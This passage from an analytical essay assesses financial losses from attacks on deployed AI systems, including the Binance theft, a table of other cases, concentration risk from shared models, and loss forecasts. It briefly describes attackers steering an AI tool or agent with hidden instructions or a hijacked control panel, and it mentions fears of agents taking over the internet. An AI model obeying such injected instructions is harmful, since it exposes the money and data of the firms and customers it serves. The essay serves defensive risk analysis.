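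The important question for correction is whether the theft would have failed without the internal AI tool. The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer and had months to work, so they might well have found another route. If they used the engineer's own access to the tool, the remedy is to restrict what the tool can reach. Those restrictions would also limit the damage if the attackers tricked the tool with hidden instructions, but Binance would then also face the harder problem of prompt injection.

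It seems fair to count Binance as a partial failure of a deployed AI system. If so, it is the first known loss above $100 million from an attack on such a system, and it was 63 times that amount. If the index a is 0.7, about one in 18 losses above $100 million would be at least that large, and if a is 1, one in 63 would be. One case isn't enough to tell which index is right, but it shows that the first very expensive failure can be much worse than the ones before it.

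### Other losses so far

Excluding Binance, the known losses from attacks on deployed AI systems are small. Losses in which AI only helped the attacker belong in a separate category, because restricting a company's AI agents does not stop a criminal who uses a different model.

| Case | Loss | Part that AI played |
|---|---|---|
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.3 billion before recoveries | The attackers used the victim's own AI tool in one step |
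| AIXBT, March 2025 | About $106,000 | An attacker got into an AI agent's control panel and made it send cryptocurrency |
| Arup, 2024 | £20 million | A fake video call deceived an employee |
| Secret Network, 2026 | $4.7 million | AI helped attackers exploit old code |
| AI-related cybercrime against Americans, 2025 | $893 million in total | Mostly a tool for criminals |

The Secret Network figure comes from the OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026). The Arup and FBI figures appear in Hinton's *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (2026). The table can't include thefts of data that has no agreed price, such as the theft through the Drift chat product.

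The insurer Allianz says confirmed AI losses remain fairly low but are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". Insurers often record AI losses as ordinary cyber or product liability claims, and employees may use AI tools their employer doesn't know about. Allianz thinks some single cases could cost the industry about $100 million, but its examples are a truck crash and a lawsuit over exaggerated claims about AI, neither of which is a security failure. Hidden losses could well make the total much higher, but it is less likely that many losses of $1 billion have gone unnoticed.

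### When many companies depend on one model

Losses can also become very large when one failure affects thousands of companies at once. Suppose 1,000 companies use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs $10 million. If the failures are independent, about 10 companies suffer one each year, losing about $100 million in total, and the other 990 or so get regular warnings.

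Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same model, and the only danger is a 1% chance each year of a flaw that hits every one of them. The average cost is still $100 million a year. But the companies lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion together in the other, so they have no small losses to learn from before the large one.

Real companies fall between these cases. Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the clearest new problem that AI poses for insurers.

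One flawed supplier can do damage on this scale without AI. The insurer Parametrix estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 cost large US companies $5.4 billion. In the PHP emergency of October 2026, attempted attacks ran into the millions within days, according to the risk analysis firm CyberCube (cited in Howard, 2026, *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers*). CyberCube also pointed out that many products contain PHP without their owners knowing it. Yet no huge wave of losses followed, so a shared weakness doesn't always lead to widespread losses.

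An attack that fools a widely used model would do more harm in some organizations than in others, depending on what each one's agent is allowed to do. It might make a bank's agent send money, a retailer's agent reveal addresses and a school's agent write a strange email. When many organizations use the same model, the largest possible loss is larger, but correction can also be faster if the developer notices the attack and can fix the model on its own servers.

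Companies can also lose money just because they depend on AI. Hinton describes a retailer that used AI for forecasting, stock and warehouses. When the underlying platform had an outage, the retailer's distribution centres went back to paper, and staff picked the wrong products. AI hadn't caused the outage, but Allianz thought that dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did. If many retailers relied on the same supplier, an attack on it could cost much more in total than the loss at any one retailer suggests.

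### Forecasts of larger losses

Published loss scenarios vary widely. In 2023 Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system and estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That scenario didn't depend on AI. Trout and colleagues describe an AI catastrophe that does about $100 billion in direct damage. They think it could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did for terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks. These scenarios are useful for planning but are weak evidence that such losses will happen.

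Some forecasts expect more losses of a familiar size. The insurer Coalition warns that AI could raise claims and premiums by making email fraud and other financial fraud more common (Underhill, 2026, *Coalition: AI Cyberattacks Could Raise Insurance Claims*). Murphy and Stone expect many more attacks on poorly defended companies. Until recently, there were more weak targets than skilled criminals with time to attack them, so a small manufacturer with old software could reasonably hope to be left alone. With AI, each additional attack takes less effort.

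More attacks would harm these companies but would also provide plenty of warnings. Roberts is more worried about large targets. He expects attackers to use the methods they used on Binance against banks and government agencies, and points out that cryptocurrency companies tend to have unusually good security. Banks, however, can often delay or reverse a suspicious transfer, a protection that exchanges lack.

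### The case for expecting smaller warnings first

Even with a heavy tail, small losses outnumber large ones. With a = 0.7, there are about 25 losses above $100 million for every one above $10 billion, and with a = 1 there are 100. Some warning will therefore very probably come before a catastrophe, unless many companies share one hidden flaw. WannaCry and Bybit were both expensive warnings, but in both cases the larger loss came before enough people had acted.

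Limits on what an AI agent may do can also prevent the largest losses. An agent that can pay at most $10,000 a day can't lose $10 billion, whatever an attacker tells it. If companies raise such limits slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, early losses will be small and the power law will overestimate the danger. But the limits have to hold across a whole company, since the thieves at Binance reached the money by moving from one employee's computer to the next.

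Amodei's fear that agents might take over the internet is harder to assess from past losses, because those agents would be more capable than any that have attacked anyone so far. But the Hugging Face breach was a small loss of much the same kind, and it came before any large one. Amodei thought agents might be able to do far worse 6 to 12 months after September 2026. Of the rules and fixes that followed the five earlier disasters, only the pipeline directive came that soon after the disaster it responded to.
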